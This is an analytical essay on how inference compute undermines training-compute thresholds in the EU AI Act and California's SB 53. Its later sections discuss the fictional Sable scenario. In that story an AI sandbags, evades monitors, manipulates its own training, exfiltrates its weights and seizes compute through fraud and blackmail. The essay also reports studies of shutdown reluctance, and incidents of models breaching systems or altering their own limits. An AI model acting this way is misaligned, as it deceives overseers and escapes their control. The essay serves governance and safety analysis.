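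One solution is to compare the model with whatever else the attacker could buy. If an experienced hacker costs $200,000 a year, $10 million pays for 50 of them for a year. A model that needs $10 million to break into a system adds little to the danger if those 50 people could do the same. METR's expenditure horizon quantifies this comparison. Similarly, OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if attackers couldn't already cause the same harm "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI could apply this criterion to test budgets as well.

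The comparison weakens the case for focusing on states, which already employ skilled hackers and may gain less from an AI model. Amateurs gain more but have smaller budgets. Brown's argument is strongest for attacks that $10 million of human work couldn't achieve, or couldn't achieve quickly enough, since hundreds of copies of a model can run at once, while a government can't train hundreds of experts in a month.

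OpenAI has also considered a measure that avoids budgets. According to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, an article on the Ukrainian news site RBC-Ukraine, the company has proposed that leading developers agree on capability thresholds, with perplexity as the closest available proxy for a model's "IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

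The usual perplexity calculation doesn't involve reasoning tokens or repeated attempts, so the same weights get the same perplexity whatever budget they later run on. Models would no longer cross a threshold just because somebody spent more on running them. But the measure would miss any danger that appears only at a large budget. OpenAI says developers could combine perplexity with other tests, but those tests would still need an inference budget.

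## Laws that count training compute

A rating based on perplexity would be the same whatever budget the model later runs on. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, doesn't depend on that budget either, and lawmakers already rely on it. The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26. Neither count changes when somebody uses a thousand times more computation to run the model, so both laws effectively treat capability as fixed before deployment.

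The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives practical reasons for counting training compute. It is a single number that reflects a model's size and the amount of training data. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, because they have to plan how many chips to use. Nobody can say in advance how much compute a model will use to answer its users. The Commission accepts that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities.

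### What each law counts

The Commission presumes that a model above 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. The count includes most of the compute that adds to a model's capabilities before deployment:

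| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Safety tests |
| Fine-tuning and other changes to the weights | Failed experiments |
| Generating private training data, including samples the developer discards | Generating training data that anyone can access |
| Training any older weights that the developer merges into the model | Training a "parent" model that the new one learns to imitate |

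The same kind of inference can therefore count toward training compute or not, depending on how it is used. If a developer has a model write 100 solutions and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, but none of it counts if a customer has the finished model write 100 solutions and keeps the best.

When a developer continues training its model after release, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and expects the developer to keep a running total of the compute used. For other companies that modify the model, the test is whether they significantly change its generality, capabilities or risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether they used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that only exceptional cases will meet this condition. A company that gives the model a thousand times more inference compute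 without changing its weights uses no training compute.

The Act allows exceptions to the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission suggests evidence for this argument, including benchmark results, expected tool use and expected context length. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include inference budgets, so a developer could support its case with benchmark scores obtained on small budgets.

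SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The harms the law is meant to prevent don't depend on training compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists, among others, contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, and a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention. Lawmakers seem to have recognized this gap, since the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

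### Inference compute in the EU's Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts. Signatories to its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, accept that risk assessments should consider "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. They also promise quick extra tests at suitable points in a model's life. The drafters suggest defining these points by time, training compute, user access, inference compute or affordances, among other things. They list inference compute and affordances separately, so they apparently didn't regard one as a kind of the other.

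The Code also suggests varying inference compute, but only as an example of good practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the relevant appendix in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation must be at least state of the art, and must match both the abilities of likely attackers and the way people are expected to use the model. Other suggested ways to do this include better scaffolds, tools and prompts. The Institute found some signs in developers' reports that they adapt inference compute, such as flexible token limits in hacking tests, and tests of help with biological and similar weapons that counted success in any of five attempts.

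The Code therefore goes further than the thresholds, but it doesn't specify an inference budget. A developer could follow it by testing at one large budget, without plotting a curve. Its safety chapter also applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations doesn't have to run these tests at any budget, unless the Commission designates the model.

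### How far inference can replace training

How much this gap matters depends on how well a lightly trained model can make up for its lack of training with a larger inference budget. Researchers first measured this in board games. In 2021, Andy Jones studied Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagons. His programs combined a trained network with a search through possible moves, so he could vary the compute for training and search separately. Programs with less training could match those with more by searching more.

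DeepMind's 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much inference compute can add to a model's ability. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives its final Elo rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The world's best human players are in the low 3,000s, so the same weights played at the level of a professional or far above any human, depending on the compute budget for each move. A gap of 2,130 points implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search, though nobody can check odds that long by playing games. Under a training-compute threshold, both versions would count as the same model.

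For language models, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that developers could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders more inference compute. The trade works only over a limited range, since a large amount of either kind of compute adds little without enough of the other. In February 2025, Ord turned such estimates into a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

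effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference.

#### The estimate from August 2026

In an August 2026 analysis for MIRI, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla collected published benchmark runs, grouped the models by estimated training compute, and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models trained with around 10^25 operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens for the whole benchmark, while those trained with around 10^24 needed 1.6 million.

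He concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. His own token counts give about 1.2, because 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, and log₁₀(14.4) is about 1.16. An increase of 1.4 orders would mean 25 times as many tokens. The 1.4 may come from misreading the ratio of 14.4, but that is a guess.

To see what the exchange rate implies, take a model trained with 3.5 × 10^24 operations. It is 1.46 orders of magnitude below California's threshold. At 1.16 orders of inference for each order of training, it needs 1.46 × 1.16 = 1.69 extra orders of inference, or about 48 times as many tokens, to perform like a model at the threshold. The table gives the same calculation for other cases:

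| Training compute | Performs like a model trained with | Extra tokens at 1.16 | Extra tokens at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10^24 | 10^25 (EU threshold) | 3 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 × 10^24 | 10^26 (California's threshold) | 48 times | 109 times |
| 10^24 | 10^27 | 3,000 times | 16,000 times |

The first two rows are well within reach of an ordinary customer. The third holds only if the trade continues for three orders of magnitude, and the data don't support that. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each run covered them once, the models used between about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question. Three thousand times 560 is about 1.7 million tokens per question, which is probably far beyond the point where scores on such questions level off.

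The estimate is also rough because each group of models covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so two models that are nominally ten times apart could be anywhere from 3 to 32 times apart. It also counts tokens rather than compute, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. The Commission's guidelines approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of training tokens. If a developer cuts training compute tenfold by reducing both equally, each falls by a factor of about 3.2, and so does the compute per token at inference. The smaller model's 14.4 times as many tokens then use only about 4.5 times as much compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. On this assumption, making up for reduced training takes less additional inference compute than the figures of 1.2 and 1.4 imply.

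### Ord's argument against the thresholds

In February 2025, Ord worried that people could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it by giving it more inference compute after its release. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. His rule of thumb gives slightly less, since each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of training compute, and four are worth 2.8. An operator could use 100,000 times the usual amount on a few important tasks instead of on every task, and a person planning an attack may have only a few tasks that matter.

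Lawmakers can't solve the problem by adding inference to the total, because a few extra tokens per question can make a large difference to what a model achieves while barely changing its total. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and inference takes about two, so a model uses as much compute in inference as in training only after it has processed about three times as many tokens as it trained on. For one of the Commission's example models, which trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, that is about 10 trillion tokens. Even the 10 billion tokens that Epoch AI allows for one attempt at its largest programming tasks would add only 0.1% to that model's total.

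Ord makes a more basic objection to a threshold that includes inference at deployment. He argues that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while the new threshold would depend on how somebody uses the object, which is much harder to police. He instead proposes a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models trained to make use of long reasoning. MIRI has proposed something similar for an international agreement, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and, separately, later training of an existing model above 10^23.

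#### The October 2025 revision

In February, Ord wrote that inference at deployment threatened to break the whole approach. In his revised report, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in October 2025, he says only that it "complicates" the thresholds and doesn't necessarily mean abandoning them. He argues that the most capable models are still likely to use a lot of training compute, and that heavily trained models benefit from extra inference too.

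He also suggests relying more on capability tests that assume a large inference budget. He thinks the EU could do this under the existing Act, because the Commission can already designate a model based on its capabilities. California would have to change SB 53 to do it.

#### Inference used during training

Ord treats inference during training as a separate case because its effects on the thresholds are almost the opposite. A developer can run a model with a large inference budget, train a new model to produce equally good answers with a small budget, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself using search, and its developers then trained its network to choose the moves that search had found. After 29 million games, the network alone played like a professional. Ord says no developer is known to have done this successfully with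 a language model.

The EU's rules do count inference of this kind, but they have two gaps. The Act's duties apply only when a developer puts the model on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve a model it keeps to itself without regulators or the public knowing. The Commission also excludes the compute used to train a parent model from the new model's total. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 9 × 10^24 operations, uses 2 × 10^24 to have it write private training data at a large inference budget, and trains a new model on that data with 4 × 10^24. The new model's total is 6 × 10^24, below the threshold, although the whole process used 1.5 × 10^25.

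Ruiloba Portilla finds this case more worrying than inference at deployment, because good training data is getting much cheaper to generate. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell about 73-fold a year. His figure varies a lot with the method, and drops to 27-fold in one version that leaves out an outlying group. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold, while Epoch AI's reply to Ord put the fall in cost at only five- to tenfold. Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether developers are using the loop.

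### Evidence that the thresholds still work

Ruiloba Portilla's data on inference at deployment support the thresholds more, because scores plateaued and the groups of models with more training compute did better at every token budget. He concludes that training compute still limits what extra inference can achieve.

Those groups differ in more than training compute, because models with more of it also tend to be newer and to benefit from better methods. A cleaner comparison is between two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger used about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service tasks, the smaller model gained more.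 The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks. If that holds for dangerous tasks, a small model with a huge budget will struggle most with the hardest of them.

Other evidence weakens this reassurance. Ruiloba Portilla points out that he studied single runs, not repeated sampling, which has no comparable plateau when the operator has a good verifier. His benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, while models' scores on AISI's hacking tests were still rising at 50 million tokens. On most of his benchmarks, the number of tokens at which models reached their best score has also grown over time.

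His finding about heavily trained models doesn't contradict Ord either. It compares models at the same budget, but an attacker could use a larger one. A model below the threshold may do worse than one above it when both get 100,000 tokens, but match that model's result when given 1.6 million. The threshold separates safe models from dangerous ones only if models below it stay safe at any budget an attacker could pay for, and his data can't show that.

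The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worry instead that the threshold will cover too many models. They expect hundreds to pass 10^25 operations within a few years, when the Act is meant to single out only the most advanced. Raising the threshold would solve that problem but make Ord's worse. At 10^26, the rules would no longer cover a model trained with 10^25 operations, which by Ruiloba Portilla's token counts would need only about 14 times as many tokens to perform like one at the new threshold.

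### Declared budgets and logged reasoning

In *The Inference Gap*, a poster at ICML 2026, Caparelli Piochi proposes regulating inference directly, arguing that capability depends on both a model's weights and how somebody runs them, so regulators need to oversee both. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in training, well below the EU's threshold, and matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. This is good evidence that training compute is an imprecise guide to capability. It is weaker evidence that inference compute substituted for training compute, because OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute and both models write long reasoning before they answer.

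The poster proposes three additions to the EU's Code of Practice:

- Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that anyone can set for a single call to the model. Auditors could check this against signed specifications of the service and its logs.
- Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget available in deployment, as well as at smaller ones.
- Providers would keep full records of a model's reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request.

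None of these needs a scientific breakthrough, as Caparelli Piochi points out, and the second would have settled several of the disputes over Pro and Deep Think modes. The weak point of the first is the phrase "single call", because an agent may call the model hundreds of times on one task, as the poster itself notes. On the five main benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' study, the limit was 16,000 reasoning tokens per call but 5 to 30 million tokens per run, so a declared limit per call would have hidden almost all of the budget. A declared limit per task would be more informative, but providers can't always tell which calls belong to the same task.

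The logs are less useful if the written reasoning doesn't match the computation that produces the answer. Caparelli Piochi accepts that whether they match is an open research question, and cites evidence that they can differ. Logs would still record how many tokens a model used, which is enough to check a budget.

### Who could enforce a budget?

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can count every token and stop a run at any point. It can limit each account, require proof of identity for large budgets, and raise the limits gradually while it watches for problems. It can also keep a safety test valid for longer by never allowing more compute than the test allowed.

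Even here, control is incomplete. A user can easily divide parallel attempts among accounts. If 100 accounts make 100 attempts each, they make 10,000 in total, and every account may look like an ordinary customer. One long run is harder to split up, but a user can copy a summary of the work from one account to another.

Nobody can do any of this for a model whose weights are published, such as DeepSeek-R1. A company that hosts the model can meter its own customers, but they can move to another host or rent chips and run it themselves. Caparelli Piochi accepts that declared budgets work only where the provider controls the computers, and would instead ask developers of open models for a statement in the model card, which users would be free to ignore.

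A licence could forbid large inference budgets, but the developer couldn't see whether users obeyed. With such a licence, the developer might also lose the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models. The Commission says that a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts use above a certain number of users, and a limit on compute would be similar. But the Commission allows reasonable safety terms for particular dangerous uses, so a narrow limit might qualify.

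In February 2025, Ord concluded that heavier use of inference made both stolen and published weights less dangerous, because running the model at scale would cost far more than the theft had saved. In October he added an exception for people who want help with only a few tasks, such as making a chemical or biological weapon. They don't need to run the model at scale, and extra inference increases the number of models that are good enough for them.

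Governments could try to control the computers instead. Ord expects this to get harder, because inference, unlike training, doesn't need one huge data centre and can run across many smaller sites. Small attacks would be almost impossible to spot through such controls, because 1,000 hacking runs at AISI's average price of about $10 each would cost $10,000, a tiny part of any large cloud company's business.

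A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to finish testing before release, at the largest budget it thinks anyone might use, because it can't limit users' budgets afterwards. It also has to allow for falling compute prices. If compute becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same money will buy more than five times as much after five years. Yet the AI Act can impose fewer duties on these developers than on others. If a model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and has a suitable open licence, its developer is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties and doesn't have to test the model for systemic risks unless the Commission designates it as posing them.

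## A fictional catastrophe that begins with a larger budget

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to guess the largest budget anyone will ever give it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI tell a story in which the developer itself runs its model for a single night on a larger budget than it has tested, and humanity eventually dies out as a result. The story fills three chapters in the middle of the book, most of which is an argument that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone.

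### Sixteen hours on 200,000 chips

A fictional company called Galvanic has just finished training a model, Sable, and runs it overnight on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved question about prime numbers. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, quotes the book's figures in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable reasons in vectors (lists of 16,384 numbers) instead of words. It produces 100 vectors a second on each of 200,000 chips for 16 hours, or about 1.15 trillion vectors in total. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a person would need 14,000 years to think them all if each vector were worth one English word.

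Sable also has two abilities that today's models lack. It can learn during a run and remember what it learns, and it performs better the more machines it runs on, which Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law". Yudkowsky and Soares compare Sable's threads to brains that share their memories, whereas separate runs of a real model can't build on each other's work.

In SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable assigns about 13,000 threads to the mathematics and uses the rest of its compute to gain knowledge and improve how it thinks. After an hour, its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors can no longer reliably recognise thoughts about escape. Sable then works out that it could achieve more without its constraints. It solves several modest theorems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it would attract too much attention.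 It also repeats certain thoughts while it works, so that the next day's training will strengthen them. The engineers like the results, train on them and release Sable to corporate customers a few days later.

Galvanic is fairly careful. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares mention AI supervisors and honeypots, which are tests that offer a model a fake chance to misbehave. But Galvanic had validated its half-dozen safeguards on earlier models, and nobody had tried them on Sable after it had spent an hour thinking on 200,000 chips.

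Sable's weights do not change during the 16 hours. Sable develops its plan using inference compute and its memory of the night's work, and only the training step afterwards makes the plan permanent. The book therefore places the dangerous capability in the trained model, but the model needs an enormous budget to show it.

### The argument from untested budgets

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make the general claim that developers have to align an AI (make it pursue the goals they intend) before it is powerful enough to kill them. The alignment, they say, must then hold in conditions that nobody could safely test. They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a good dictator of the country. Bob may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still beat him up, so his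 behaviour there tells them little about what he would do with an army.

The claim is mostly about successive generations of AI, but it can also apply to one model at two budgets:

1. Testers run a model at budget A and find nothing dangerous.
2. An operator runs the same weights at a much larger budget B.
3. Nobody has observed what the model plans or does at B.
4. If a failure at B could be permanent, the first run at B is also the first real test, and nobody can learn from its failure.

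This is a reason to fear B only if two other things are true. First, the model's ability must rise steeply enough between A and B to make permanent harm possible, since otherwise people would survive the failure and correct it. Second, the model's behaviour must change, since a model that was trustworthy at A and behaved the same way at B would just be more useful.

Evidence on the first premise varies by task, as AISI's curves showed. Sable's run takes 3.2 million chip-hours, which would cost $6.4–12.8 million at $2–4 per hour. That is close to the $10 million that Brown attributes to a state attacker and about a million times the price of AISI's average hacking run. Nobody can reliably project a capability curve that far.

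The second premise could hold in two ways. Longer reasoning might itself change what a model says or tries to do. Or the model might keep the same goals but see options at B that it didn't have at A, like Bob with his army. Experiments that vary the length of reasoning can test only the first possibility, because they never give the model a real chance to escape control. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that testers could trick a weaker AI into believing it had such a chance, but they reply that an AI that testers can fool differs from one that sees real options.

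### Does behaviour change with longer reasoning?

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. They asked Claude models and open models to reason for up to 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, or not at all, and set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high effort. One task mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant sentences full of numbers, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned for longer. When the models chose how long to reason, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions with five distracting sentences fell from 70% to 30% as its answers grew longer. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

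The team also gave the models 15 sets of questions related to safety, and most models' answers changed little with more reasoning. But the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. Without reasoning, it tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation, while with a large budget it often described a reluctance to stop existing. These questionnaire answers don't show that the model would plan an escape, but a tester who used only the shortest setting would have missed the change.

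Results from 2026 are mixed on whether more deliberation makes models safer. Some developers train models to reason about explicit safety rules before they answer, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes the broader hypothesis that deliberation improves safety. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) provides the clearest support, using harmful requests that a model has to piece together from a long text. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. For this model, a test at low effort would have greatly overstated the danger at high effort.

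Other studies found the opposite. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), Qwen3 models answered ordinary logic questions more accurately as they reasoned more deeply, but a measure of lost alignment on deliberately altered questions rose steadily. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), researchers trained two small models to reason. About 40% of the responses with extended thinking were harmful, compared with 1.9% and 4.2% of those without. Two-thirds of the harmful ones mentioned safety or ethics in the reasoning, so the model had noticed the problem and still gone ahead. But the models chose when to think at length, and they may have done so more often on prompts that were already likely to produce harmful responses.

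Extra reasoning can also cause harm without changing a model's goals. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight models that control an agent moving through a simulated environment in real time. Raising reasoning effort above the default increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per run. Active collisions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, but passive collisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1, largely because the agents took longer to respond.

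The effect of reasoning is hard to measure. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two models wrote almost the same number of tokens on arithmetic questions at low and high effort. A study that compares effort settings may therefore find stable behaviour only because the amount of reasoning hardly changed. Comparing naturally short and long answers has a different weakness. In *Value Leakage* (2026), longer reasoning went with less biased estimates in most models. But the models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that they were biased against, so the bias may have affected the length.

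This evidence supports a weaker premise than the story needs. Behaviour depends on the budget, so a safety result at A is an unreliable guide to behaviour at B. But the direction of the change differs between models and tasks, and none of these studies found a model that became secretive as its budget grew. They also tested far smaller budgets than Sable's. Its run contains about 280 million times as many vectors as the largest reasoning budget that Gema and colleagues requested, which was 4,096 tokens.

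### Raising the budget in small steps

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, objects that the book draws a sharp line between harmless and lethal AI when progress has so far been continuous. In the discussion below his post, he says he doesn't expect a safety technique to work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. He expects failures of growing size first, which would give humanity many chances to respond, but he thinks it could miss them all.

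His position suggests a simple procedure for increasing a compute budget. Galvanic could have run Sable on 200 chips the first night and doubled the number every night, reaching about 200,000 on the eleventh. All the earlier runs together would have used about as much compute as the last one, so the precaution would have doubled the total compute and taken ten extra days. In the story, Sable's new way of thinking doesn't set off any alarm because the monitors stop working, so the engineers would also have had to track how much of its reasoning they could interpret. A drop at 400 or 800 chips would have been the useful warning.

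This procedure suits parallel compute better than serial compute. Brown observed that only a month-long run can show for certain what a model does at the end of a month, and the same is true of a year. A developer that doubled the length of its tests from six weeks to three months and then six would spend ten and a half months testing before it could begin a year-long run. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro after three months. The developer could instead pause the long run every few weeks for inspection and treat each stage as a test, but that works only if the inspectors can spot a bad plan before the model carries it out.

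The forum comment *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity* questions the story's jump in capability. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis while its makers are impressed by modest theorems, which implies that they had badly underestimated it. The commenter expects a company to find a poor version of parallel scaling first, measure how it improves at small scale and tune it before paying for a large run. Galvanic does none of this, and it doesn't seriously test Sable's abilities before release. The commenter still thinks such a jump is possible, and that smoother progress would be less dangerous but not necessarily safe.

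Yudkowsky and Soares have several answers. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an especially slow scenario among the plausible ones, and that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they call the story an illustration and outline a version with no breakthrough. In that version, AI systems gradually take over more of the economy and people patch each problem as it appears, until on an ordinary Tuesday the systems become able to seize control if they try. AI in Context's video is somewhat closer to that version. Its Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, because the makers wanted to show that the danger may not require a new kind of AI.

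In the discussion of Barak's post, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky says that even if progress is continuous, people still have to generalise from failures they can learn from to failures that kill them. Another commenter illustrates this with an invented model whose chance of seizing power rises by one percentage point a day. If the model acts only when it thinks the chance is at least 23%, it behaves well for 22 days. Testers could trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, and it would act on day 18, with an 18% chance of success. If its threshold were 99%, the same trick would provoke an attempt that was 94% likely to succeed. Raising the budget in small steps would give no warning of such a model, because its behaviour would change suddenly even though its ability rose gradually.

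Barak answers that this assumes a single AI that cares only about taking over. With many copies running at several companies, some would misjudge their chances or get caught. If each attempt had a 1% chance of detection and the copies acted independently, there would be a 95% chance of detecting at least one of 300 attempts. Copies that coordinated, as Sable's do, would give far fewer independent chances of detection. Current models fit Barak's expectation better than the commenter's, since Claude Sonnet 4 openly said it was reluctant to be turned off. That is weaker evidence about later models, which may be better at hiding such things.

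### Who notices a $10 million run

A run of Sable's size is also expensive, so someone has to approve it. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post written soon after OpenAI announced o3, argues that high running costs reduce some dangers. In an older scenario, a company uses the chips that trained a human-level AI to run several hundred million copies of it, which together overpower humanity. That looks much less plausible if each task costs about $3,000, the post's estimate for o3's high setting. A terrorist group that stole such a model would also struggle to pay for much output.

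But in the story, the people who pay for the run see its results and are pleased with them. A bill shows how much compute a model used, but not what it planned. To learn that, the payer has to be able to read the model's reasoning. Sable doesn't reason in human language, and the post is optimistic about oversight only if developers keep models doing so.

Outsiders may not even know how much a developer spends on a run. In a comment on the post, the writer Gwern argues that a model like o1 exists in large part to generate training data for its successor, so a developer has reason to keep its most expensive runs to itself. Galvanic's overnight run is one of these. Gwern also says that extra search improves results quickly at first but that the gains soon level off until the developer trains a better model to guide the search, which is a reason to doubt the story's jump.

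Cost also protects people for only a limited time. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given capability level falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, what costs $10 million today would cost between $10,000 and $80,000 in three years, which many companies could spend without senior approval. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* that Galvanic's carelessness is one of the weakest points in the story, and that it could have chosen not to connect so many chips. They expect real companies to be less careful, and argue that the most reckless developer matters most. Even if three companies raised their budgets in small steps, a fourth that skipped those steps would still run the dangerous test.

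### Compute a model obtains for itself

All these precautions assume that the operator sets the budget. After its release, Sable steals its own eight-terabyte weights and acquires 2,000 chips through a mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted capacity in existing server farms. An unmonitored copy runs on them continuously. The chips provide 1% of the computing power Sable had on the first night, but they match that night's total compute in 67 days. At $2–4 per chip-hour, Sable would be using $96,000–192,000 of computing a day, which the chips' owners might well notice. A smaller theft would be easier to hide but would take longer to reach the same total.

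For an AI that can do this, the deployer no longer chooses budget B, and the deployer's limit is only as effective as the security around the model. In Apollo's terms, whatever the model could do with the extra compute is already a reachable capability, even if its official budget is small.

No real model is known to have supplied itself with compute on this scale, but real models have shown parts of the behaviour. An unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its Deep Think mode, almost always passed tests that appear to involve changing its own token and context window limits. Breaking into a computer or editing a settings file is much easier than keeping 2,000 stolen chips running for two months.

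A developer can test for this danger without first paying for budget B. A model has to use the compute it already has to obtain more, so testers can give it budget A and check whether it tries to get more and whether it succeeds. Sable might have passed this test, because it made its plans during the large run that Galvanic gave it. So testers would have to repeat the test at every new budget, before connecting the model to systems from which it could take more compute.
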